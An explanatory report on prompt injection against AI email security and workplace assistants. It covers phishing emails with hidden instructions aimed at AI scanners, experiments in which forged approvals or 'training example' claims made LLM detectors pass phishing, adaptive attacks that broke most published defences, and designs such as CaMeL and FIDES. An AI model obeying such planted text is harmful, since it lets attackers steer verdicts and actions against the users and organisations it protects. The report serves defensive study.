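In August 2025, a researcher named Anurag analysed a phishing email that seemed to be aimed at both its recipient and an AI tool. According to Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection*, the visible part warned that the recipient's password was about to expire. The email's plain-text version, which mail programs usually don't show if there is a formatted one, contained another block of text. The blog promptbait (2025) describes this text as an attempt to send an AI tool into long chains of reasoning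 so that it would not label the email as phishing.

Red Hot Cyber's *AI Phishing is here! ChatGPT, click here now to avoid losing access!* (2025) says the attackers were targeting the AI systems that security teams use to sort threats. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, more cautiously calls the hidden text in the email "possible" prompt injection. The email is good evidence that someone attempted prompt injection, but no security tool is publicly known to have misjudged the email because of the hidden text.

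An email sent on September 6, 2025 posed as an invoice from Booking.com and contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify it as harmless, along with irrelevant comments in several languages. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* attributes the finding to StrongestLayer, which sells email security, and suggests that the mixture of languages was meant to confuse scanners that check an email's language.

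Later attackers also targeted assistants. Barracuda, for example, found emails with hidden instructions for summarisers. On October 22, 2026, the email security company Sublime Security saw a series of fake invoices for around $88,000, most of them sent to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) explains that these emails included invented earlier replies for the human reader and invisible instructions for any agent that summarised or acted on the mail.

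Attackers who put invisible text in email may be targeting ordinary filters rather than AI. Microsoft (2026) searched email for characters that people can't see but a language model can read, expecting to find prompt injection. It found phishers using them to break up words that ordinary filters look for. Matches rose from about 21,000 messages on February 8 to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). Counting every match as an attack on AI would greatly overstate the number of such attacks.

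### Tests on language-model detectors

Since the real cases don't show whether hidden text works, the best evidence comes from experiments. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested web pages, because a screening tool may open the links in an email. They imitated the login pages of ten well-known brands and placed each of 25 misleading messages in eight parts of each page, making 2,000 versions. They counted a refusal or an unreadable answer as a success for the attacker, since either can break an automated system.

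Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, inserted a direct order into 1,000 phishing emails. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tried several kinds of manipulation on 100 phishing emails. One combined two forged approvals, supposedly from earlier checks, and another was a single sentence presenting the email as a training example.

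| Test | Model | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koide and colleagues: misleading text in web pages | GPT-5 | 100% | 60.1% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 15.3% |
| Hasan and colleagues: a direct order | GPT-4o | Not given | 95.8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Not given | 98.7% |
| | Grok-3 | Not given | 87.7% |
| Li, Huang and colleagues: forged approvals | GPT-6 Astra | 64% | About 43% |
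| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% | About 44% |
| | Three GLM models | 77–81% | About 69–75% |
| Li, Huang and colleagues: "training example" claim | Llama Guard 3 | 52% | About 20% |

Li, Huang and colleagues report the share of flagged emails that then got through, such as 33% for GPT-6 Astra. The last column converts this into a share of all 100 emails, assuming that the added text didn't help a model catch any emails it had missed. The GLM models' losses are close to what random variation would produce, since language models in the study changed 4% to 9% of their verdicts when they received the same input again.

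In Li, Huang and colleagues' study, Llama Guard 3 had the worst result, missing 62% of the phishing it had caught before. Meta trained this small model specifically to classify harmful content, so building a tool for safety work doesn't necessarily make it harder to mislead.

Direct orders had little effect in Hasan and colleagues' test, and the models might have missed some of the phishing emails anyway. In a further test, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in polished business language. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of the rewritten emails. When the researchers added six kinds of misleading text to the rewritten emails, it missed only 2.9%, possibly because the added text gave the emails away.

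False evidence worked better in the other two experiments. Koide and colleagues had most success with claims that a page was for education or research. Li, Huang and colleagues also tested JEV, a commercial tool that answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of text. Forged results that gave a verdict on the email got 10% to 24% of flagged emails past JEV, while text that only claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval, got 3% to 5% past it. The same forgeries never worked when JEV was checking for openly harmful requests. Phishing detection may be more vulnerable because no single feature identifies a phishing email, so each extra piece of apparent evidence can affect the verdict.

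Koide and colleagues tested a defence that marked the page's content as untrusted, looked up each brand's real web addresses and checked the format of the model's answer. It cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5 to 0.3% on the pages they had built. On 25 real phishing pages to which they added misleading text, it cut the success rate from 52% to 8.9%.

How well a detector works also depends on the instructions a company gives it. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) ran 220,000 evaluations with 11 models and ten sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails when its instructions put security first and 97% when they put efficiency first. Differences in instructions may help explain why GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than GPT-4o, caught only 64% of the emails in its test. Li, Huang and colleagues asked only whether each email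 was phishing or legitimate, while Hasan and colleagues listed warning signs in their main instructions.

### When the sender really is a colleague

Mail servers can check whether a message came from a server that the sender's domain has approved. A phishing email from a hijacked account passes this check because it did come from an approved server. A tool that looks at the sender's history may also find years of harmless emails to the same person.

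Litvak's experiment shows how a sender that looks legitimate can mislead a model. Some prompts included a check of whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, which worked well on ordinary phishing. When the attacker registered one domain and used it for both the sender address and the link, the share of phishing emails that detectors with these prompts caught fell by as much as half. Of the explanations Litvak examined from these failures, 98% treated the match as a sign of legitimacy. An intruder in a colleague's account doesn't need to register a domain, and can put the harmful page on the company's own file-sharing service so that the link looks internal too.

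A phishing email's content can also deceive AI tools. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested AI agents that manage an inbox. Six agents caught every phishing email in a sample from older public collections. The researchers then had a language model write new emails, without hidden instructions, and improve them based on the agents' responses. Four of nine other agents caught fewer than 10% of the new emails and went along with more than 45% of the requests in them.

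Emails that posed as the next step in existing work were more likely to get past AI screening than those that appealed to urgency and authority. When Tan and colleagues replaced the references to existing work with appeals to urgency and authority, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 100%, though on a small batch of emails. The researchers had to invent the existing work, but an intruder in a real mailbox can continue a real conversation, as Barracuda's testers did with one of the chief executive's.

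A company can't solve this by treating internal email as suspicious. Microsoft's guide to teaching its agent gives "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing" as an example of a bad lesson, because the agent would then flag too many genuine messages.

Some signals remain, many of them outside the message, such as a sign-in from a new place, or the unusual recipients and rarely visited links that Ho and colleagues' detector looked for. Microsoft is extending its agent, in preview, to handle alerts about suspicious inbox rules and about accounts hijacked through *password spraying*, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Covering inbox rules is useful because Barracuda's testers created two rules to hide security alerts.

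In August 2025 attackers used a hijacked business account to send phishing emails to other organisations, with code that an AI system had probably helped to disguise. Microsoft (2025) says that it blocked the emails using signals from the attackers' infrastructure, their behaviour and the context of the messages, which AI-written disguises leave largely unchanged. For example, an attacker can easily improve the wording of an email but still needs a website for the link to open.

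### What a wrong verdict costs

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on what the tool can do next. The permissions that Microsoft lists for its agent's phishing work let it read email and manage alerts. They don't include deleting email or disabling accounts. A company could give another tool wider powers:

| What the tool can do | If it wrongly says "harmless" | If it wrongly says "malicious" |
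|---|---|---|
| Label an email for an analyst | The analyst is more likely to miss it | The analyst spends a few minutes on a harmless email |
| Close reports | The phishing email stays in the inbox and nobody looks again | An analyst reads the report |
| Release blocked email | The employee receives a phishing email that security has apparently approved | A genuine email stays blocked |
| Search all mailboxes and delete copies | Every copy stays | A genuine notice disappears from every mailbox |
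| Disable accounts | An intruder keeps access | An employee can't work until someone restores the account |

With the agent's accuracy of about 80%, four of every five "malicious" verdicts are right. Letting such a tool act without waiting for an analyst is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong action does less than four times the harm that a right action prevents. Deleting an email probably meets this condition if the company can easily restore it. Disabling an account might be justified at three in the morning, when no analyst is awake and an intruder could write to hundreds of colleagues, but it might not be at noon on payday if the account belongs to the person who runs the payroll.

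This calculation treats the tool's mistakes as accidental, but an attacker who can influence its verdicts can choose which mistakes it makes, and will choose harmful ones. For instance, someone planning payment fraud might try to make the tool lock out the finance director just before the transfer. No such attack is publicly known, but the experiments give little reason to assume that a model would resist it.

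A tool that searches every mailbox has access to far more private data than Dana's assistant, and it reads hostile text all day. By Willison's rule of thumb, it would become dangerous if it could also send data out. Microsoft lets customers run its agent under an existing user account, which gives the agent all of that account's permissions. Microsoft recommends a separate identity with only the permissions the agent needs. A hurried administrator who connects their own account instead could give a tool for sorting reports an administrator's permissions.

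It would be safest to let the tool raise alarms but never dismiss them, because an attacker would then gain much less by persuading it that an email is harmless. But at the accuracy Microsoft measured, analysts would have to read about 880 more emails for every 1,000 reports, which is most of the work the company bought the tool to avoid. A compromise that takes less of their time would be to let the tool close most reports but require a person to check any email that contains hidden text, asks for a login or changes where money goes.

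## Filters and system designs against hidden instructions

A security team can have a person check a doubtful email. But when Dana asks an assistant about train tickets, it answers in seconds, without anyone checking what its search retrieved, so the assistant's maker has to use software to defend against hidden instructions. The maker can try to keep the model from obeying hostile text by filtering the text out, marking it as untrusted or training the model to ignore it. The maker can also assume that the model will sometimes obey, and restrict what the model can do when that happens.

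Microsoft (2025) uses both filters and restrictions built into the system's design. Filters, markings and training are *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to work. A restriction can be *deterministic*, meaning it stops a particular attack every time, whatever the model writes. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but nobody yet knows how to detect injected instructions deterministically.

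### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Microsoft calls its marking technique *spotlighting*. The software alters the untrusted text before the model receives it, and the standing instructions explain the alteration and forbid the model to obey anything in the altered text. There are three versions:

- *Delimiting* puts a random marker before and after the text. An attacker who can't guess the marker can't fake the end of the passage.
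- *Datamarking* puts a special character between all the words, so that every part of the passage looks different from the user's request.
- *Encoding* turns the whole text into a code such as base64, which the model can read but which looks nothing like an ordinary instruction.

The versions differ in how easy they are to build, how well they work and how much they interfere with the task. For example, a model that has to decode a newsletter may summarise it less well.

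All three still rely on the model to follow the developer's instruction and ignore the attacker's. Spotlighting gives the model a clearer label, but Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage could influence the model more than its label.

Microsoft's classifier, Prompt Shields, examines text before the model acts on it. Microsoft trained it on known attacks in several languages and keeps updating it. When it detects an attack, the application has to block the text or respond otherwise, and the security team can receive an alert. Aim Labs got EchoLeak past a classifier of this kind by addressing its instructions to the employee instead of to Copilot. Microsoft's researchers have also tried a detector called TaskTracker, which checks the model's internal activity for signs that it has strayed from its task.

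David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C views spotlighting more favorably, as a way to make attacks harder.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew which defence they faced and kept trying. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products need such defences.

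Most of the researchers' automated attacks used trial and error. A language model proposed wordings, their software scored how close each came to succeeding, and the model used the scores to propose better ones. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

Two of the 12 defences were mainly against *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. These are the results for the other ten:

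| Defence | How it works | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Above 90% for each |
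| PIGuard | A separate classifier looks for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and flags any action that happens both times | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The benchmark's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the developers of Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% success rate against it. Those figures would have badly misled a company choosing a product.

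As in EchoLeak, many of the successful attack texts read like ordinary office procedure, so a stricter classifier could catch them only by flagging more legitimate mail. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

These conditions favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, and their search had access to each classifier's confidence score after every attempt. Someone emailing Dana's company from outside can't see those scores. But an attacker can subscribe to the same assistant and practise on their own account, as Cato AI Labs in effect did with Copilot. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer among several, since they are easy to add and stop careless attackers.

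### Success rates for models released in 2026

Models have become much harder to fool since then, at least in their makers' tests. Anthropic publishes detailed figures in its *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, the browser results for Opus 4.8. The Decoder and the Japanese site TechFeed reported the figures for Opus 5.

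| Model | What the model was doing | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Writing code in a restricted setting | 200 | 0% |
| | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browsing the web | 1 | 31.5%, or 0.5% with added safeguards |
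| | Mixed tasks | 1 | 0.5% |
| | Mixed tasks | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (summer 2026) | Mixed tasks | 1 | 0.2% |
| | Mixed tasks | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Browsing the web | Not reported | 0% in 129 scenarios |

The mixed tasks belong to a benchmark that Anthropic built with the security firm Gray Swan and two government institutes, one British and one American. It covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control, and draws on 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had come to score too well for the results to be informative.

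Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Resistance to hidden instructions depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack while coding, but most attacks eventually succeeded while it was operating a screen. In Copilot Cowork, a poisoned skill got past the newer Opus 4.7 every time PromptArmor tried it. An employer therefore can't assume that a product containing Opus 5 will have the same rate as the model had on a benchmark.

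Test results also depend on the kind of attack. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covers only attacks that OpenAI already knew, against the connections between the model and other services. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, a good score on known attacks is weak evidence of security. Opus 5 had no failures in the 129 scenarios, but if those were a random sample of real situations, its true failure rate could still be up to about 2.3%.

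### How a low rate adds up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Opus 5, p is 0.002. That gives an attacker a 3.0% chance of succeeding at least once in fifteen attempts, not far from the 2.0% in the test. Over a thousand attempts the chance rises to about 86%, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing.

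But the 86% is probably too high, because attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows this for an older model, tested on the older Gray Swan benchmark. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. By the formula, that should become 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured figure was 63%. Presumably attacks nearly always fail in some situations and succeed within a few attempts in others.

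A thousand attempts with a 0.2% chance of success each give two successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If successes come in clusters, most attackers may get none while a lucky one gets dozens. Clustering also helps an attacker who has succeeded once, because the same wording is likely to work again.

In a real attack, a search would still have to retrieve each email and the other stages would also have to succeed, so fewer emails would work. But an attacker who needs only one finance director's session, and can wait, may still find the odds acceptable.

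David C's argument that prompt injection may never be fully fixed concerns this remaining risk, and it applies to filters, markings and training. The Decoder notes that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025. The newer models' results don't refute the argument, because it allows for the risk to be reduced, though not removed. How small the risk has to be depends on how much damage one failure could do. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and to ask what the worst result would be. If the organisation couldn't tolerate that result, the task may not suit a language model.

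David C also suggests recording failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. Given the figures above, this is good advice, because defenders have many chances to notice an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts.

### CaMeL and a plan made before reading

CaMeL, from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is an agent design based on the assumption that the model can be fooled. It uses two language models, an arrangement known as the *Dual LLM pattern*. One plans and never sees untrusted text, while the other can only read that text.

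Suppose Dana asks an agent to find the price in a hotel's latest email and send it to Lee.

1. The planning model receives Dana's request and nothing else. It writes a short program with four steps: find the hotel's latest email, extract the price, look up Lee's address and send Lee the price.
2. Ordinary software, called an *interpreter*, runs the program one step at a time.
3. To extract the price, the interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools. It returns a value, and the planning model doesn't see this either.
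4. The interpreter keeps a record with every value of where it came from and who may see it. CaMeL's designers call these records *capabilities*.
5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks it against the company's rules. Lee's address came from Dana's contacts and Lee may see the price, so it sends the message. If the address had come from the hotel's email, a rule could stop the message or have Dana confirm it.

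If the hotel's email contains a hidden instruction to forward Dana's salary file to a stranger, the reading model may try to obey, but it cannot open files or send anything. The plan does not include a salary file, and the email arrived too late to change the plan.

The hidden instruction can still change the price. If the program expects text at that point, the reading model could return a sentence with a phishing link, and Lee would receive it from Dana. A stricter program would accept only a number.

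*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) examines what a company would need before relying on the design. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which is convenient for developers but makes it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. The paper recommends a smaller language built for security. It also explains that a sandbox is no substitute for CaMeL, because a sandbox that permits email will permit an email containing secrets, whereas CaMeL can check where each message's contents came from.

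When agents work together, hostile text that one agent reads can also reach another through the first agent's output. Morris II spread between mailboxes in much the same way. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents because of this risk.

### FIDES and labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES design lets the agent decide its next step as it works but tracks everything the agent has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, and Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the version now available to programmers.

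Every piece of text gets two labels. *Integrity* is trusted or untrusted, depending on whether someone outside the developer's control could have written it. *Confidentiality* is public, private or, for the most sensitive personal data, user identity. When the agent combines two pieces of text, the result takes the more restrictive label on each scale. With 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted, and 0, 1 and 2 for the levels of confidentiality, the rule is

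(i₁, c₁) combined with (i₂, c₂) = (max(i₁, i₂), max(c₁, c₂)).

Before the agent uses a tool, the software compares the labels of everything the agent has read so far with what the tool accepts. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, and a stranger files a report with a hidden request to publish the project's passwords.

1. The agent reads the report, which the software labels untrusted and public.
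2. The model is fooled and opens the file of passwords. The software allows this but labels the contents private, so the session is now untrusted and private.
3. The model tries to post the passwords as a comment. The comment tool accepts only public material, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to decide.

If the report had contained an instruction to overwrite a file, the session's integrity label would have blocked the write, because the file-writing tool does not work once the agent has read anything untrusted.

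No step requires the model to detect the attack, but the developer has to choose the rules well. A comment tool that checked only confidentiality would still post a stranger's phishing link, because the link contains nothing private.

By default, the new version also hides untrusted text from the main model, which receives a placeholder instead. A second model, which has no tools, summarizes the text, and the summary keeps the untrusted label. This requires a second model call, and the agent works from summaries instead of the original text.

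### Labels on the Slack AI attack

In PromptArmor's theft of the API key, Slack AI's context window held a stranger's post and the developer's private note. Slack did not use such labels, but they would have looked like this:

| Text | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's post in a public channel | Untrusted | Open to the workspace |
| The developer's note containing the key | Trusted | Private |
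| Both together | Untrusted | Private |

The middle column of Microsoft's scheme applies unchanged to workplace messaging, but the "public" category needs to separate what is open to colleagues from what is open to everyone. The contents of a public Slack channel may be secret from people outside the organization.

Showing the answer to the developer is harmless, because the developer is allowed to read both texts. But the link is dangerous, because it would carry the key to an outside server. To prevent this, Slack's software would have to treat an outside link as a message to outsiders and block any that the model had composed from private material. The developer would then have seen the false error notice without a working link, and the key would have stayed in Slack.

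A less drastic rule would allow an outside link only if it matched, character for character, one in a retrieved message. The attacker didn't know the key, so no link in the attacker's post could have contained it. (A model choosing among several planted links could still reveal a little by its choice.)

The second demonstration, in which an employee asked for a manager's messages and got a phishing link, is harder to stop. The attacker could write the whole link in advance, and it contained no secret, so a confidentiality rule wouldn't block it. An integrity rule could remove links that came from untrusted text, but the company has to decide whose text to trust. If it trusts all its employees, it trusts the attacker, who had an account in the workspace, and anyone who has taken over a colleague's account. If it trusts only the person asking, the assistant can't give Dana the link to the expenses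 form, because somebody else posted it.

A workable compromise might be for the assistant to present links as its own only when they come from channels that administrators control. It would show any other link as a quotation, with the poster's name and the site it leads to. Employees could still click a bad link, but they would at least see who posted it.

### How much useful work separation prevents

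The usual complaint is that these designs stop assistants from doing what people want them for. Office workers often make requests like "deal with whatever the customer asks for in this email". CaMeL's planner can't write a plan for that without reading the email, which comes from outside. In FIDES, one untrusted email makes the rest of the session untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. Microsoft acknowledges that this can be too cautious.

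David C passes on an even simpler rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A model that reads someone's text should drop to that person's privileges, so an assistant reading a customer's email could do only what the customer may do. The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop Dana's assistant from looking up the price list the customer wants.

Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that it completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* likewise describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as fairly modest, and its security as much better than that of spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues broke both of those defences more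 than 95% of the time on the same benchmark.

"Provable" refers to what the agent does with its tools and data, not to whether its answers are true. The 7-point loss is an average over tasks that researchers wrote. It would be greater for an employee who mostly answers requests from outsiders, and close to zero for one who mostly moves figures between the company's own systems.

FIDES keeps more information available to the planner in two ways. It hides a tool's result only when reading it would make the session's labels more restrictive, so the planner still sees everything else. It can also let the planner learn something from hidden text in a fixed form, through *constrained decoding*, which limits the words a model can produce. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a stranger's email can make the answer wrong but can't add a new instruction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical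 Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the general principle that the agent can't base its actions on the hidden contents until a further secure step has processed them.

When a design blocks an action, the software can ask the user to approve it. A design that blocks too much will therefore produce too many approval requests. Microsoft admits that its current requests are coarse and wants better ways to explain why the user has to decide.

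A company could, however, apply the two designs selectively. It could let its assistant read and draft freely, while applying strict labels only to the few actions that could do serious harm, such as changing bank details or writing to all staff.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers who can't rebuild an agent around labels can use a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from Willison's lethal trifecta and lists three properties:

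- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Until injections can be reliably detected, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. A task that needs all three requires human supervision or another reliable check. Property C is broader than the third part of Willison's trifecta because it includes any change the agent can make, such as deleting a file.

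Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders. Without B, it has no real mailbox to leak, as in a test system. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person must check each draft. An agent may also change its configuration partway through. For example, it may research on the open web, then have outside communication permanently disabled before it opens internal files.

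The rule is easy to remember and would have flagged Copilot Cowork at once. It is harder to apply than it looks because C can be present without anyone intending it. EchoLeak showed that Copilot had C because displaying a picture could contact an outside server, even though a chat assistant that only answers questions seems to have just A and B.

Restricting A to trusted senders doesn't work against lateral phishing either. Meta gives close friends as an example of people to trust, but lateral phishing comes from the hijacked account of just such a person. An agent with only A and C can also do harm. De Ceukelaire tricked a support chatbot into emailing a phishing message, which it could write without any private data.

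Meta says the rule isn't meant to cover misinformation in an agent's answer, which it counts among the less serious results of an injection. Microsoft similarly tells developers they can do without FIDES if the worst outcome is a wrong answer rather than a wrong action. This distinction doesn't work for insider phishing, because a wrong answer can do harm once an employee acts on it. Permiso's false security alert and the bank account number in Bargury's demonstration were both wrong answers of this kind. The strongest designs available therefore protect data and tools much better than they protect the person reading the answer.

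### What workplace products use

The large products rely mostly on several imperfect layers of defense. In its 2025 account, Microsoft lists carefully written standing instructions, spotlighting and Prompt Shields, followed by measures that limit the damage. Companies can use sensitivity labels and data loss prevention rules to keep certain files out of Copilot's answers. Microsoft also blocks known ways of getting data out, such as pictures and some untrusted links, and requires the user's consent for certain actions. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. In separate guidance, Microsoft tells developers to assume that injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

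Blocking known routes for leaking data is a deterministic defence, but it guarantees protection only against the routes on the list. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it looks for variants of each reported problem, but it missed one variant, ReLeak's picture attack.

Slack's guardrails are also mainly filters, as was Google's response to SafeBreach's attacks on Gemini. Anthropic adds safeguards around its browser agent, and the fall from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8 shows that such layers can help a lot even when the model itself is fairly easy to fool.

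Labels are only beginning to move from research into products. In 2025 Microsoft listed FIDES under research, and in May 2026 it released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for programmers who build their own agents. Programmers have to switch it on and label each data source themselves, and the software treats any unlabelled source as trusted and public. A programmer who connects a shared mailbox and forgets to label it could therefore have FIDES running and still let a stranger's email through as trusted text. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would make new agents stop and ask far more often.

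## Access, sign-in, settings and training that an employer controls

Most companies buy their assistants ready-made, so they can't change how Copilot marks a stranger's email or which sites its page may load pictures from. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped EchoLeak. But employers decide which files each employee can open, how people sign in, which outside apps can connect to their accounts and how the finance team confirms a payment. These controls can limit what an attacker gets or stop the attack at a later stage, but they don't make a model better at ignoring planted instructions.

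### Files that everyone could open but few could find

Suppose a manager needs to share a folder of salary reviews with six people and shares it with the whole company because that is quickest. For years nobody else opens the folder, because nobody else knows it exists. Then an employee asks the assistant how the company decides pay rises, and the assistant's search finds the folder. The assistant has followed the permissions correctly. The manager made the mistake of giving too many people access, which administrators call *oversharing*.

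*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which Copilot helps an employee plan her goals and mentions that her job ends in February. Bargury told John that Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Bargury said companies had relied on the effort of searching to deter curious people, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

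Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, its customers had years of leftover files and unmanaged permissions, and relied on files being hard to find to keep them secure. More than 30 million people now have paid Copilot licences. People also often keep their access to a project's files after the project ends, as Schafer (2026) notes in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*.

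Insider phishing does more damage when employees have access to files they don't need. If a junior employee can open the finance team's invoices, an intruder in that employee's account may be able to find a payment to redirect without taking over a second account.

Three security companies have published measurements: Varonis' *State of Data Security Report* (2025), Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) and Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026).

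| Company | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Varonis | 1,000 organisations | 90% had sensitive files open to all employees through Copilot, with more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to everyone on average |
| Concentric AI | A selection of its customers, January to June 2025 | 57% of the records shared with a whole organisation contained sensitive information |
| Cyera | Hundreds of companies' Microsoft 365 systems | More than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee in a typical company |

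All three sell products that find or fix such files. The 90% could include organisations with only a few exposed files. Concentric AI excluded values below 1,000 because it assumed those customers had already dealt with the problem, and this exclusion raises its averages.

Concentric AI also reports that, over six months, Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per customer, while the average customer had just over 3,000 interactions with it. That is nearly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, far more than an answer could use, so the count probably includes records that Copilot never used in an answer. Even so, the measurements make it likely that most large companies have a serious oversharing problem.

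Many companies don't thoroughly review permissions before they start using AI tools. Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK. According to Schafer, 76% said their organisations had deployed or tried AI tools that use Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% reported thoroughly reviewing permissions first. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, gives the 43% as a share of organisations that had deployed AI agents. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports that two-thirds of organisations in a survey by CoreView, another software company, had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data.

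In November 2026 Microsoft announced the general release of an agent that helps administrators with the clean-up. It answers requests such as "Find overshared sites in my tenant" with a prioritised list, and can also list sites that have no owner. Somebody still has to decide who needs access to each site, which is hard when there is no owner to ask.

A quicker measure is Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides a chosen site from Copilot. It suits sites that hold sensitive files, such as merger plans, but it doesn't change who may open those files, so an intruder with a link to a file can still read it.

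### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

A company can also block Copilot from using certain emails and files, even if the employee is allowed to read them. An administrator creates a data loss prevention policy that names a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", and Copilot should then keep the contents of anything with that label out of its answers. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot Chat replied that it had found an email but couldn't disclose its contents.

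That test followed a repair to the policy. In January 2026 it had stopped working for the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails from both. No attacker was involved; Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in those folders despite their labels.

Customers first reported the fault on January 21. Microsoft's advisory is dated February 3, and by February 10 the company was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by February 24. Some customers therefore had the fault for at least 20 days. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* says Microsoft dated the start to late January, but Microsoft 365 for IT Pros raised the possibility that the error had always been there.

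Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails* reports that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the Copilot fault affected. A notice about it also appeared on a support site for NHS workers in England. According to GMX, the NHS said that the emails had stayed with the people who wrote them and that the fault had not exposed patient information.

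Microsoft made the same point, correctly, that nobody saw anything "they weren't already authorized to see", since the folders belonged to the person asking. But the policy exists to restrict Copilot even when the user has permission. If an intruder had taken over a finance director's account during those weeks, Copilot could have summarised the director's confidential emails on request, despite the company's policy. There is no report that this happened.

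An administrator who checked the settings during the fault would have found a correctly configured policy. Administrators can catch such an error by putting a labelled test email in each folder and periodically asking Copilot about it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros argued that Microsoft should have tested Sent Items, since confidential messages obviously end up there.

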